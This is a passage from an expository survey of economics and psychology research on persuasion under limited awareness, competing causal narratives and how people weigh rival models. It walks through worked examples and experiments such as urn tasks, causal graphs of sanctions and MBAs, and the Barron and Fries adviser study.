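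In many markets, only some consumers have thought of a product's possible adverse effect. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist in such a market and find that the firm is less likely to disclose when more consumers are unaware. Suppose unaware consumers would pay 100 for a drug, while those who suspect a side effect would pay 60. Revealing that the side effect is mild would worry the first group and reassure the second, so that everyone would pay 80. If more than 80% of consumers are unaware, a firm that charges everyone the same price does better to keep quiet, because selling to the unaware consumers alone at 100 earns more than selling to everyone at 80.

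Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, find a similar pattern in financial advice. An expert knows of more possible states than an investor does, and he chooses which to mention before she decides how much freedom to give him. He reveals all the remaining states if she is already aware of many, but only some or none if she is aware of few. A less aware investor tends to let the expert choose from a larger set of projects, which gives him a reason to keep her unaware.

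A sender gains by raising a new possibility when it makes him look better by comparison. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a buyer doesn't know her supplier's costs and hasn't thought of every level they could take. A supplier may tell her that some firms have higher costs than she had imagined, because this makes him look efficient. If she has overlooked only the more efficient firms, no supplier tells her about them.

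Raising a possibility also affects what the sender can do next. In *Information Design with Frame Choice*, by Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys, the receiver lumps together some situations that the sender can tell apart. The sender designs an investigation, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does, but first decides whether to point out the difference. If he doesn't, she can't see part of what the investigation could reveal. If he does, she revises both her probabilities and her preferences, which may make her easier or harder to persuade.

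When senders compete, the receiver will hear of a possibility if at least one of them gains from raising it. Clinics that treat A or B would never mention C to the patient, but a clinic that treats C would, and the others can't make her forget it. In the contests between models described earlier, rival senders could return a maximally open receiver to her prior. Here the prior itself has changed, so even if the clinic that treats A convinced her that the symptom meant nothing, her belief in A would return to 45%, not 60%.

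Competing senders help the receiver less when their products share a defect. If every drug for A has the same side effect, none of the makers wants patients to think about it until one of them develops a drug without it. The buyer who had never heard of ratings is better off, because the first seller to show him a rating of 5 also teaches him that ratings exist. He can then ask the next seller why she hasn't shown him hers.

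### Leaving room for something else

Philosophers of science call the same difficulty the problem of new theories. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. A Bayesian astronomer in 1900 could not have given that theory a probability, because nobody had thought of it, and he could not have used Bayes' rule to work out what probability to give it when it appeared.

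One reply is that the receiver should have kept some probability for "something else." A new theory would take its share from that reserve, and the probabilities of the old theories would not have to change just because someone had thought of it. This would also give the receiver some protection. If the patient had started with 54% for A, 36% for B and 10% for something else, C could begin with at most 10%. The symptom would then raise it to at most 47%, compared with 73% when the doctor chose the weight.

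But to use the catch-all in Bayes' rule, she needs to know how probable the symptom is if she has something else, and that probability is an average over illnesses she can't list. If none of them causes the symptom, the symptom rules out "something else" and A goes back up to 60%. If all of them always cause it, "something else" rises to 53% and A falls to 28%. She can't say how likely A is until she settles on a value for that probability.

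It is also unclear how large the reserve should be. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) treats this as part of a wider puzzle about how people seem able to reason about their own limited awareness, even though they can't control which possibilities they are unaware of and each discovery takes them by surprise. For instance, a patient with a rare combination of symptoms has more reason to expect an illness she has never heard of than a patient with a cough in January.

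In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson rejects the common view that Bayesianism needs amending because catch-alls such as "something else" are defective. On her account, a person whose awareness grows learns to distinguish possibilities she had previously lumped together. The patient would then be dividing "something else" into C and the remaining illnesses. Bayesianism may therefore not need amending, but the patient would still have to decide how much of the probability of "something else" to assign to C, and the doctor can still influence that decision.

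### Urns and a wet lawn

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep the old odds. They showed 344 participants 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, without revealing how many of each it held. The participants estimated the share of each kind. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, which participants had not known about, showed them a ball with a new value, and poured all the second urn's balls into the first. The participants then estimated the shares again.

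Since the original balls were still there, the ratio between the two old shares should not have changed. On average it hardly did. The true ratio was 0.67, and the mean change in the four groups ranged from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.02. Only one group's shift was statistically significant, and it was tiny. Estimates for the old values fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, so participants had not just repeated their earlier answers. But only 68 of the 343 participants with usable ratios kept theirs exactly constant. In the three groups without a significant shift, the ratios that changed rose about as often as they fell, so reverse Bayesianism describes the average much better than individuals.

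Very few participants allowed for values other than the two they knew. The experimenters had warned 193 of them that balls with new values might be added at any point, but 182 of these gave estimates for the two known values that added up to exactly 100%.

The warning may still have affected them. Before the new balls appeared, the experimenters asked participants for the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. Those who had heard the warning asked for about 137 tokens on average, and the others for about 110. Becker and colleagues conclude that people felt more hope than fear about the unknown, though they add that people tend to ask higher prices for uncertain prospects anyway. The two groups' payments also depended on different urns, so the warning may not explain the whole gap.

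In a second experiment, 174 students drew marbles from virtual urns, 30 times from each. After each draw, they estimated how many marbles there were of each color they had seen so far, and how many of all other colors combined. The average estimate for other colors started high and fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third of the students still expected a new color after the last draw. Whether people allow for possibilities they haven't seen seems to depend partly on whether someone asks them to.

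The old odds again held on average, but the reserve did not work as the catch-all reply requires. If a new color took its share only from the reserve, its estimate plus what was left of the reserve would equal the old reserve, but the sum was between 1.2 and 2.3 times as large. Becker and colleagues attribute this to "unpacking," the tendency to give a possibility more total probability when its parts are spelled out. But seeing a new color is also evidence that the reserve was too small, so some of the increase may be sensible learning. The researchers reply that learning should matter less later on, whereas the effect grew with each new color. But the reserve had usually shrunk by then, so a new color was a bigger surprise.

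If the patient behaved like these students, a reserve of 10% would not limit C's starting probability to 10%. If naming C doubled the reserve and C took all of it, C would start at 20%, and the symptom would raise it to 67%.

The urns also made it unusually easy to see that the old odds should not change. In the published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), participants again kept the old odds when the new world contained elements of the old one. When the whole regime might have changed, they eventually abandoned their model of the old world for a completely different one. A sender who can persuade people that the world has changed may therefore not be constrained by the old odds either.

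*Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth* (Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn, 2024) came closer to testing the effect of a mere mention. In one of its stories, rain overnight was unlikely, but the lawn is wet. If the chance of rain was 15%, and the lawn is wet on 99% of rainy mornings and 5% of dry ones, the wet lawn raises the probability of rain to 78%. The story then adds a reminder that the neighbor has a sprinkler, which rarely turns on by accident.

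In the theory, a person recomputes her beliefs as if she had known about the sprinkler from the start, assuming only what she has been told. Being reminded of the sprinkler should leave the probability of rain at 78%, because the 5% already covered every other way for the lawn to get wet. If the neighbor then says that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain should fall to 19%. The patient had no figure like the 5%, because her 10% applied only to people with A or B.

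In the first of two experiments, 81 people heard about both causes at the beginning, and 156 heard about the second only after judging the first given the evidence. Of these 156, 80 judged the first cause again before learning whether the second had occurred. Fuchs and colleagues report that answers largely matched the theory. But they told everyone that the second cause was very unlikely, and a persuader who wanted to explain away the rain would give it a higher probability.

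## How can a causal story change what the same correlations mean?

A homeowner who blames a wet lawn on the sprinkler can have the sprinkler repaired, but one who blames the rain can do nothing about it. In political arguments too, both sides often accept the same statistics but recommend different policies because they disagree about what causes what.

Economists represent such disagreements with causal graphs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. The arrows may not form a loop. The graph doesn't specify how strong an effect is or whether it is positive or negative, because both come from the data. A sender who proposes a graph therefore has less freedom than Pat's broker, who could choose every probability in her model.

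### One record, two policies

The main example in Eliaz and Spiegler is a debate about sanctions on a hostile country. The public wants the country's regime to fall. In the example, a hawkish policy (sanctions) and a dovish one (no sanctions) work equally well, and the regime falls half the time under either. The third variable is nationalism in the rival country, which is strong only when the policy is hawkish and the regime survives. If 60 of 100 past policies were hawkish, the record looks like this:

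| Policy | Regime | Nationalism | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Fell | Weak | 30 |
| Hawkish | Survived | Strong | 30 |
| Dovish | Fell | Weak | 20 |
| Dovish | Survived | Weak | 20 |

An advocate of the dovish policy proposes the graph policy → nationalism → regime, in which sanctions inflame nationalism and nationalism keeps the regime in power. Nationalism was weak in every dovish episode, and across both policies the regime fell in 50 of the 70 episodes with weak nationalism, so a dovish policy appears to have a 71% chance of success. The regime never fell when nationalism was strong, and a hawkish policy leaves nationalism weak only half the time, so its chance appears to be half of 71%, or about 36%.

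An advocate of the hawkish policy proposes policy → regime ← nationalism. In this story, nationalism rises and falls independently of policy, and sanctions work when it is weak. Nationalism was weak in 70% of episodes, and the regime fell every time a hawkish policy coincided with weak nationalism, so a hawkish policy appears to have a 70% chance of bringing down the regime. A dovish policy works only half the time when nationalism is weak and, Eliaz and Spiegler assume, never when it is strong, so its chance appears to be 35%.

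Both advocates quote correct frequencies and combine them wrongly. For any data, the chance that the regime falls under a given policy is

P(falls | policy) = sum over weak and strong nationalism of P(nationalism | policy) × P(falls | nationalism, policy)

The dovish advocate leaves the policy out of the last term, so he uses the 71% success rate for all episodes with weak nationalism, although 30 of the 50 successes in those episodes came under hawkish policies. The hawkish advocate leaves it out of the first term instead. He treats nationalism as weak 70% of the time under any policy, although it was weak in only half of the hawkish episodes.

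### Choosing by hope

In Eliaz and Spiegler's 2020 theory, the public adopts the pairing of story and policy that offers the best prospects if the story is true, after allowing for any dislike of the policy itself. They find this plausible in politics because one voter has so little influence that a comforting mistake does him almost no harm.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver, who judges a story by how well it fits the data, would reject both stories here. If each graph's probabilities are set to match the record, these 100 episodes are over a million times more likely under a graph in which policy doesn't affect the regime than under either advocate's graph. But a public that chooses the most hopeful story would reject the true graph, because under it no policy has more than a 50% chance of success.

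Which false story looks more hopeful depends on what governments have done in the past:

| Share of past policies that were hawkish | Chance for a dovish policy under the dovish story | Chance for a hawkish policy under the hawkish story |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 90% |
| 60% | 71% | 70% |
| 90% | 91% | 55% |

When hawkish policies are rare, nationalism is nearly always weak, so there almost always seems to be an opportunity for sanctions to work. When hawkish policies are common, nationalism is usually weak only when the regime has fallen, so weakening nationalism looks like the way to bring the regime down. When either policy is popular, it therefore produces data that favor the other side's story. Ambuehl and colleagues write that such narratives "feed off each other."

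The two stories are equally attractive when about 59% of past policies were hawkish. Eliaz and Spiegler interpret this share as a long-run average, with public opinion swinging between the two stories. These swings occur only if the public is willing to move well away from its ideal policy, which in the example is an even mix. If the public disliked doing so enough, the hawkish share would never reach 59%, and the hawkish story would prevail alone.

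*Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025) illustrates the same feedback with masks in the pandemic. The claim that masks do nothing is attractive when most people wear them and cases are low, because it implies that people could stop wearing them without cases rising. When few people wear them and cases are high, the claim that masks work is more attractive, because it implies that wearing them would bring cases down. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* extends the theory to a society with several groups, in which a false story can hold a coalition together.

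### When the data must rule out the alternatives

Anyone with the record could have seen that it contradicted both advocates' causal stories. If policy affected the regime only through nationalism, then among episodes with weak nationalism, the regime would have fallen equally often under hawkish and dovish policies. Instead, it fell in all of those hawkish episodes and half of the dovish ones. If nationalism were independent of policy, strong nationalism would have been equally common under both policies, but it was not.

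The receivers in *Causal Persuasion* know the exact correlations among all the variables they have heard of, and they reject any graph that conflicts with those correlations. The sender can't lie about the data, but he chooses which variables to mention.

A naive receiver accepts any graph that is consistent with the data. If two variables are correlated, an arrow in either direction is consistent, so a sender can claim that one causes the other without revealing anything else. For example, union membership and wages are correlated, so a labor union can convince a naive receiver that joining raises wages. A sophisticated receiver would reply that well-paid workers may be more likely to join. She accepts the union's claim only if it holds in every graph consistent with the data.

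Sometimes mentioning one more variable is enough to convince someone. Suppose people with MBAs earn more only because ability and social skills lead to both MBAs and high earnings. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree itself raises pay, so it mentions job experience, which also raises earnings. Experience and MBAs are unrelated in the whole population, but among people with the same earnings, those with less experience are more likely to have an MBA.

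The employee considers whether high earnings might instead lead people to take MBAs. If so, experienced people would earn more and therefore hold more MBAs, but they don't. The only graph of the three variables that matches the data is MBA → earnings ← experience, so she accepts the school's false claim.

The sender can generally convince a sophisticated receiver that X causes Y by revealing one cause of Y that is unrelated to X, provided that X and Y are correlated and Y doesn't cause X. If X does cause Y, he can instead reveal two variables that are unrelated to each other and affect Y only through X. If he has neither option, he may need to reveal any number of variables, or may be unable to persuade her. He can never convince her that X causes Y when Y actually causes X. For example, if high wages lead workers to form unions, no selection of variables will convince her that unions raise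 wages.

It is often harder to show that a causal link doesn't exist. Suppose the employer wants to talk the employee out of the MBA and tells her that ability affects both MBAs and earnings. Among equally able people, the two are still correlated because of social skills, so she keeps the arrow between them. The employer has to reveal every common cause before she will remove it. *Causal Persuasion* uses this result to explain why many people still believe that immigration raises crime. Immigrants often settle in cities and poor areas, and anyone trying to change that belief would have to account for settlement patterns, local economies, demographics and every other common cause to make the correlation disappear.

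But even the sophisticated receiver never suspects a common cause that nobody has mentioned, though a statistician would consider one at once. If the employee did too, she could conclude from the facts about experience only that earnings don't cause MBAs, not that MBAs raise earnings. The school's argument therefore depends as much on her not thinking of a common cause as on its choice of variable.

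### Who speaks first

The order in which senders speak can decide which story the employee believes. Suppose some people get an MBA because they won a scholarship in a lottery that is otherwise unrelated to earnings. If the employer speaks first and mentions the lottery, the employee concludes, by the same reasoning as before, that high earners choose to take MBAs. This is also false, but it keeps her from enrolling. If the school then brings up experience, no graph of the four variables fits the data, so the school has no story to offer her.

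If the school speaks first, the employer can no longer use the lottery. To persuade her, he has to reveal two variables, ability and social skills, instead of one.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory favors whoever speaks last, because the receiver will adopt a new model that fits the data only slightly better than her current one. In *Causal Persuasion*, she keeps her causal graph until new facts contradict it, even if another graph fits slightly better. Once the data have ruled out an arrow, she can't add it back, because she remembers the variables she has learned about.

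In the union debate, naive workers who believe that unions raise wages aren't persuaded by a critic who says that high-wage industries attract unions, because both accounts fit the correlation. They change their minds only when new evidence contradicts their story. *Causal Persuasion* uses a 2004 study by John DiNardo and David Lee as an example of such evidence. The study compared workplaces where a vote to unionize had narrowly passed with those where it had narrowly failed, and found no difference in outcomes. Under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule, by contrast, the critic could have won the workers over with a few well-chosen anecdotes, and the union could have won them back with others.

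Much of the first-mover advantage comes from assumptions about the receiver. She keeps her graph whenever she can extend it to cover the new facts, and in the MBA example she can't infer a hidden cause. *Causal Persuasion* acknowledges that if she could, experience and the lottery together would show her that MBAs and earnings must share a hidden cause. The employer could then answer the school with the lottery alone, and the school would get no lasting benefit from going first.

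A sender can sometimes persuade a naive receiver to give up a true belief. When she finds that one arrow in her causal graph is wrong, she rejects the whole graph. So a sender who can't refute the belief he dislikes may refute a different one and offer a replacement graph that changes both. *Causal Persuasion* calls this "persuasion by nitpicking."

### Do people check the arrows?

Ambuehl and Thysen tested whether people choose the causal story that promises them more or check the stories against data. In 2025, they had 414 participants at the University of Zurich decide how much to invest by following one of two advisers. Each adviser had a graph linking the investment, the payoff and two other variables, and predicted what the participant would earn. With high stakes, one adviser typically promised about 72 Swiss francs and the other about 48. Participants could open up to 18 charts of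 correlations in the data, but nobody explained how to use them to test a graph.

In the 14 rounds where one adviser had the right graph, the average participant chose that adviser 10 times. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three fifths of participants could generally use all the available correlations to reject a wrong graph, though they still chose at random in about a fifth of rounds. Another 24% could use only some kinds of correlation, and 17.5% made no consistent use of the data. The median participant opened just four charts, often ones on which the two graphs disagreed. Tripling the stakes did not improve the results.

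Only 3.8% followed the more attractive promise. About 18% chose cautiously, picking the adviser with the better worst case or the smaller investment. When Ambuehl and Thysen withheld the graphs and the data, about a third of choices followed the higher promise. That share fell below a tenth once the screen showed what each choice would pay if it turned out to be wrong. About a quarter of the time, participants using the original screen also picked an option that was worse in every case, so many of the apparently hopeful choices were probably mistakes. *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, by Ambuehl and Thysen, had listed people who follow attractive promises as one of three main types in earlier experiments.

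These results are evidence against the hope rule, but they don't test it in voting, the case for which Eliaz and Spiegler proposed it. The participants lost money when they were wrong, whereas a voter loses almost nothing by being wrong. Voters also rarely have exact charts of the relevant correlations, and many might not look at them if they did. In Ambuehl and Thysen's online pilots, over 80% of participants refused to open even one chart.

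### Sixteen rows and two stories

In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) gave people a table of data and tested whether a story could change how they read it. In the main version, half of the 16 rows were blue and half were green, and the outcome was "on" in half the rows of each color. The third column showed a triangle only when the row was blue and the outcome was on. Participants chose how often to play blue. They earned a dollar if the outcome was on, minus a cost that grew as they moved away from an even split. Since color made no difference to the outcome, they should have stayed at 50%.

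Some participants then read in a "chain" story that triangles appear only with blue and that the outcome is always on when there is a triangle, so they should choose blue more often. Others read in a "collider" story that blue always fails without a triangle, so they should choose green more often. Both stories describe the table correctly. By the arithmetic of the sanctions example, someone who believed the chain story would expect blue to succeed two thirds of the time and green one third, while someone who believed the collider story would expect blue to succeed only a quarter of the time.

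Charles and Kendall ran this version with 1,527 people online and 103 students at the London School of Economics. Online, those who read the chain story chose blue 18 percentage points more often than those who read the collider story, and the students' results were similar. Both shifts were smaller than the theory predicted. In another table, green succeeded two thirds of the time and blue only one third, but the chain story still led many participants to favor blue.

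It is less clear how much the explanation mattered. A bare instruction to choose blue more often than green worked almost as well as the chain story. Participants who read the chain story also chose blue 7 points more often when the table contained the pattern than when it didn't, but a gap of about 4 points existed before they read any advice. Some people may simply have done what they were told. To check this, Charles and Kendall excluded the 47% of the online sample who had followed the chain story when the table didn't support it. The remaining participants responded in much the same way.

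The gap before any advice suggests that many participants had already thought of the chain story themselves. When Charles and Kendall asked 201 other people to write advice about the same table, 37% correctly said that color made no difference, about 15% described the chain, and 2% described the collider. Those who described the chain mostly followed it, and their descriptions misled people who later read them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver never thinks of a model on her own, but here the receiver often had to weigh a sender's story against one she had already invented.

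Participants who read both stories made choices that fell, on average, between those of people who had read only one. That average could have arisen if some believed one story and the rest believed the other, so Charles and Kendall asked another group how likely each story was to be true. Of these participants, 92% gave both stories some probability, and those who thought the chain story relatively more likely also chose blue more often. However, 40% of their pairs of answers added up to more than 100%. Ambuehl and Thysen's participants couldn't show this averaging in their choices, because they had to follow one adviser or the other.

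Charles and Kendall found a similar pattern in debates on ten real subjects, including gun rights and taxation. They asked 200 Republicans and Democrats how often each of two opposing stories applied to each subject, and 94% of the 2,000 answers gave some weight to both. This is weaker evidence of averaging, because someone could be sure that arming citizens deters criminals in some places and supplies them with guns in others.

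Averaging the two advocates' stories in the sanctions debate would weaken the influence of both. If 60 of 100 episodes had been hawkish, someone who gave the stories equal weight would estimate the regime's chance of falling at about 53% under either policy, close to the true 50%. But if 90 of the 100 had been hawkish, he would expect a dovish policy to succeed 59% of the time and a hawkish one 50%, so he would still favor the dovish policy even though it works no better.

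## Do people adopt the model that fits best?

Charles and Kendall's participants mostly gave some weight to both causal stories, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver keeps the model that fits best and drops the other. Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people combine models or choose one, because researchers can't observe which models people have in mind or what they think each one implies. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, avoided this problem by giving people two models of a simple random process and telling them what each implied.

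### Two robots and two bags

In the task, two bags, A and B, each hold six balls, some purple and some orange. A computer picks a bag at random and draws a ball from it. The participant sees the ball's color and states the probability that it came from bag A. She doesn't know what the bags contain, but she knows that one of two robots filled them, that each robot was equally likely to have done so, and how each would have filled them. Each robot represents a model because its way of filling the bags determines the probability of drawing each color from each bag.

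In one version, the first robot puts one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, while the second puts five in A and one in B. If the ball drawn is purple, the second robot fits better, because half of its twelve balls are purple, compared with a third of the first robot's. The chance that a purple ball came from A is 83% under the second robot and 25% under the first. If the ball is orange, the first robot fits better, because 67% of its balls are orange, compared with 50% of the second robot's. The chance that an orange ball came from A is 63% under the first robot and 17% under the second. The screen displayed the chance of A under each robot, so participants only had to decide how to use the two numbers.

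The table gives the answer that each of four rules would produce in this version. The last column gives the share of answers, across all versions of the task, that came within two percentage points of each rule's answer.

| Rule | Chance of bag A after purple | Chance of bag A after orange | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the best-fitting model | 83% | 63% | 33% |
| Average the models, ignoring fit | 54% | 40% | 18% |
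| Adopt the worst-fitting model | 25% | 17% | 12% |
| Average the models by Bayes' rule | 60% | 43% | 8% |

The shares come from 300 Americans who each did seven tasks online in April 2024. About 28% of their answers matched none of the rules. The most common rule, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume, accounts for only a third of the answers.

People who followed the second rule gave the two robots equal weight, which was right only before they saw the ball. They used the ball to learn about the bag but overlooked that it was also evidence about which robot had filled it. For people who reason this way, a model's poor fit is no protection against being misled by it. If Pat, the fund investor, had averaged this way, the broker's claim that high returns prove a fund is good would have raised his confidence that the fund was good from 43% to 71%. Averaging correctly would have raised it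 to 64%.

The average answer was only about five points from the Bayesian one, but few individual answers were close to it. A reader who saw only the average could have concluded that people handle competing models well.

Some of the answers that followed the worse-fitting model were probably slips. When people saw the same robots and the same color twice, and adopted a single model both times, they switched models in 16% of cases, which suggests they misapply their own rule about 9% of the time. But slips can't explain all of these answers, because 27% of the answers that followed a single model followed the worse one. Aina and Schneider estimate that about a fifth of the people who consistently adopted single models chose them on grounds other than fit, such as a fixed preference for one robot or for whichever made the more confident prediction.

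### Moving the same way whatever the color

In the version with the table above, someone who always adopts the best-fitting model becomes more confident in bag A after either color. Aina's theory of tailored stories predicts such Bayes-inconsistent beliefs, and the experiment tested this directly. Two pairs of robots came up twice, so Aina and Schneider had 300 pairs of answers in which the same person had seen both colors from the same robots. Half of these pairs of answers were Bayes-inconsistent. In 41% of all pairs, both answers moved in the direction the best-fitting models implied, and in 9% both moved the opposite way.

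Careless answers could also produce pairs like these, so Aina and Schneider later ran a version in which the two robots disagreed only about how strongly a color indicated one bag. The Bayesian answers were the same as before, but adopting the best-fitting model no longer led to inconsistent beliefs. In this version, 9% of pairs were inconsistent, compared with 55% among people who did the original task at the same time. This is good evidence that the conflict between the models caused most of the inconsistency.

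About 36% of the original participants adopted a single model in at least six of the seven tasks, while a third never did. Participants who did better on a short test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an intuitive but wrong answer, were less likely to rely on a single model. Answers that followed Bayes' rule took more than three times as long as answers that followed one model. People may therefore select a single model partly to save effort.

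### Changing the task

In February 2025, Aina and Schneider ran the task with 592 new participants in three groups, varying several features that might have encouraged people to select a model. One group did the original task. Another was not told how likely each robot was, as is usual when people hear rival explanations in real life. The third had to press a key five times to see the prediction each robot implied. In all three groups, about 44% of answers followed the best-fitting model. The third group revealed both predictions in 84% of tasks, so they did not ignore the second model just to avoid the key presses.

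A further study in December 2025, with 586 participants, included a group who saw three robots. In one task, the third robot predicted the answer that a Bayesian would give after averaging the other two, so participants could give the Bayesian answer by copying it. But the best-fitting model was the most popular choice, with 28% of this group's answers, compared with 10% for the third robot. The third robot's fit was the average of the other two, so it could never be the highest. A truthful adviser who offered a compromise between two explanations would have the same problem, because one of the extremes will always fit the evidence better.

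In the group that saw two robots, though, 42% of answers followed the best-fitting model exactly. Adding a third model made this less common, and more people averaged without regard to fit.

All these participants saw only one ball at a time and had no reason to want it to come from either bag. Aina and Schneider point out that people might behave differently if they had a stake in the answer. It is also unclear whether people would compare the models again as evidence built up or stay with the first one they adopted.

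### The students who averaged

Qiao gave a similar task to 193 students at Purdue University and found that most averaged. Each student saw two carts, each with two urns of 20 balls, and used the color of one ball to judge which kind of urn it had come from. The carts corresponded to the robots in Aina and Schneider's experiment, but the students had to work out for themselves what each cart implied.

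When the students had no reason to prefer either urn, 29% of their answers were within two points of the Bayesian answer, and only 5.5% were that close to the best-fitting model's answer. Qiao then used a statistical method to assign each student the rule that best explained all 27 answers, allowing for errors. It classified 132 students as Bayesian and 33 as adopting the best-fitting model. The other 28 seem to have kept the prior they were given.

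The two-thirds figure probably overstates how many students applied Bayes' rule. In seven of Qiao's nine problems, the Bayesian answer is within two points of the prior, so a student who ignored the ball would also have come close to it. The classification was designed to identify such students, but it had no separate category for people who average without regard to fit. In these problems, averaging would have given answers less than ten points from the Bayesian ones, and Qiao estimates that students' answers typically differed by about 13 points from what their own rule implied. Many of the "Bayesian" students may therefore have been taking a plain average.

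That still leaves a large disagreement, since only about a quarter of the answers in Aina and Schneider's main study matched either kind of averaging. One possible reason is that people who are shown each model's prediction are tempted to pick one of them. Qiao tested this by showing the predictions to another 85 students. Of their answers, 36% were within five points of the Bayesian answer, compared with 48% in Qiao's main study, and 17% were close to the best-fitting model's prediction, compared with 12%. The comparison is rough because the students were different, but it suggests that displaying the predictions explains some, but not most, of the gap.

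The participants also differed. Qiao's students sat in a laboratory while an experimenter read the instructions aloud, then took a ten-question quiz that paid 50 cents per correct answer. Aina and Schneider's participants worked alone online. If selecting a model saves effort, it should be less common among people who have just had the task carefully explained to them.

The estimate for the students also depends on the assumption, in Qiao's main analysis, that everyone makes errors of the same size, whichever rule they follow. When Qiao dropped that assumption, the number classified as adopting the best-fitting model rose from 33 to 63, about a third of the students. Most of the additional students had scattered answers that were classified as noisy averaging in the main analysis.

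Most disputes outside the laboratory involve models that are much harder to compare than two carts of colored balls. Qiao cites a 2025 experiment by Robin Musolff and Florian Zimmermann in which greater complexity made people more likely to act as if only one model were possible, although their stated beliefs still allowed for both. If this holds more widely, studies that measure only beliefs, such as those by Qiao and by Aina and Schneider, may understate how often people rely on a single model when they act.

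### Thirteen cents

In another part of Qiao's experiment, students earned 25 tokens if the ball had come from one kind of urn, labeled X, and 5 tokens if it had come from the other. This payment didn't depend on their answer, and they could win a separate prize for accuracy. The 20-token difference was worth only about 13 cents, but it raised belief in X by about 8 points among students who adopted the best-fitting model.

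Qiao suggests that the preference moves people from one model to the other by changing which seems to fit better. In one problem, seven students gave answers close to those of the best-fitting models when the payments were equal. When X paid more, six of them gave answers close to what the other model implied. By contrast, Ambuehl and Thysen found hardly anyone who just followed the more attractive promise. A preference may affect people's answers more when it can influence their judgment of fit than when they have to choose openly between hope and evidence.

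The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. If it is right, the payment should have had more effect on students for whom the two models fitted almost equally well. The estimates point in that direction, but there were only 33 such students, so the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it. Qiao also asked only for beliefs, so we can't tell how much of the 8 points came from students who switched models. The students who adopted the best-fitting model also gave more extreme answers than the others even when the two carts were identical and there was no model to choose, so the classification may partly have picked out people who like extreme answers.

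### An adviser with a motive

In an experiment about financial advice, Barron and Fries replaced the bag-filling robots with people who had an interest in what others believed. An adviser and an investor both see whether an invented company succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They know that the company changed its chief executive once in those years, and that its chance of success was constant before the change and constant after it. The investor has to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive. Before he does, the adviser sends him a story made up of the year of the change, the chance of success before it, and the chance after it.

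In one of Barron and Fries's examples, the true chance of success was 66% under the old chief executive and 50% under the new one, who arrived in year 6. An adviser who wants the investor to be optimistic can say that the new chief executive arrived in year 3 and raised the chance from 33% to 72%. This story has the same form as the claim that an entrepreneur turned a corner after his second failure. The adviser cares only about the 72%, but the false date and the 33% make it more believable. The earlier date credits the new chief executive with more of the good years, and the 33% explains the failures at the start.

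Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investor didn't know which kind he had. In one condition, the adviser also knew the true numbers, so her message might contain information. In the other, she had seen only the same ten results as the investor, and he knew it.

Barron and Fries measured a story's fit by the probability it assigns to the ten results. In the adviser's story above, each success in the early years has a probability of 33% and each failure in the later years has a probability of 28%, and the fit is the product of the ten probabilities. The story specifies the chances exactly, so the calculation doesn't require averaging over a prior.

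Investors whose adviser had a reason to talk the company up ended with higher estimates than those whose adviser had a reason to talk it down. Investors with a biased adviser also ended further from the truth than those whose adviser gained from accuracy. Both effects appeared even when the adviser knew nothing that the investor didn't. In that condition, suspicious investors could have ignored the message and studied the ten results on their own.

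The effect was not large. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), a registration for a follow-up study, puts the baseline level of persuasion in that condition at 4.8 percentage points.

How well a story fit the data affected what investors believed, although they did not always choose the better-fitting story when the difference was small. Barron and Fries tested this in several ways, because each story states its conclusion outright and investors might have moved toward the adviser's last number without considering the fit. They sent some investors only the claim about the current chief executive and others the claim with an explanation. Claims with good explanations persuaded people more than claims with bad ones. In another treatment, they worsened the fit of the stories, and investors became less likely to believe them.

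Advisers seem to have understood this without being taught the theory. They exaggerated in the direction that paid them, but adjusted the date and the earlier success rate so that the whole story still fit the data. When Barron and Fries showed investors the true account alongside an adviser's story and asked which was closer to the truth, the investors chose the adviser's story 49% of the time.

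Random guessing would have produced almost the same figure. But investors responded to fit when Barron and Fries varied it, so they were probably not just guessing. More likely, the advisers' stories explained ten years of results about as well as the truth did. An investor who judges only by fit has little chance of telling such a story from the truth with so short a record.

An investor may have good reason to listen to an adviser who has no extra information. He may think the adviser has studied the ten results more carefully than he has, and some advisers did gain from accuracy. The experiment by Batmanov and Galaty, due to run until the end of 2026, should help show how much of the effect comes from this kind of trust.

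### Attempts to protect the investor

Barron and Fries tried three ways of protecting investors. They told some what the adviser stood to gain, gave others a nudge, and gave others private information about the company. None brought the average investor closer to the truth.

The result for disclosure supports one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's more doubtful assumptions, that receivers take too little account of a sender's motives. An investor may also find it hard to act on a disclosure. If he knows that the adviser wants a high estimate, he can infer which way her story is likely to be wrong. But he still doesn't know when the chief executive changed, and he still needs some explanation of the ten results.

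Disclosure could still be useful. According to a calculation in the follow-up registration, Barron and Fries had an 80% chance of detecting a protection that reduced persuasion by 2.7 points, with 90 advisers and 90 investors in each treatment, about the size of most of their earlier ones. That reduction is more than half of the advisers' original 4.8-point effect. A warning that removed a third of the adviser's influence would be worth having, but an experiment of this size would probably fail to detect it.

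In a separate treatment, Barron and Fries asked investors for their own estimates before they heard from the adviser. The investors still moved toward the adviser's claim, and moved further when her story fitted the data better, as the receiver in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model would.

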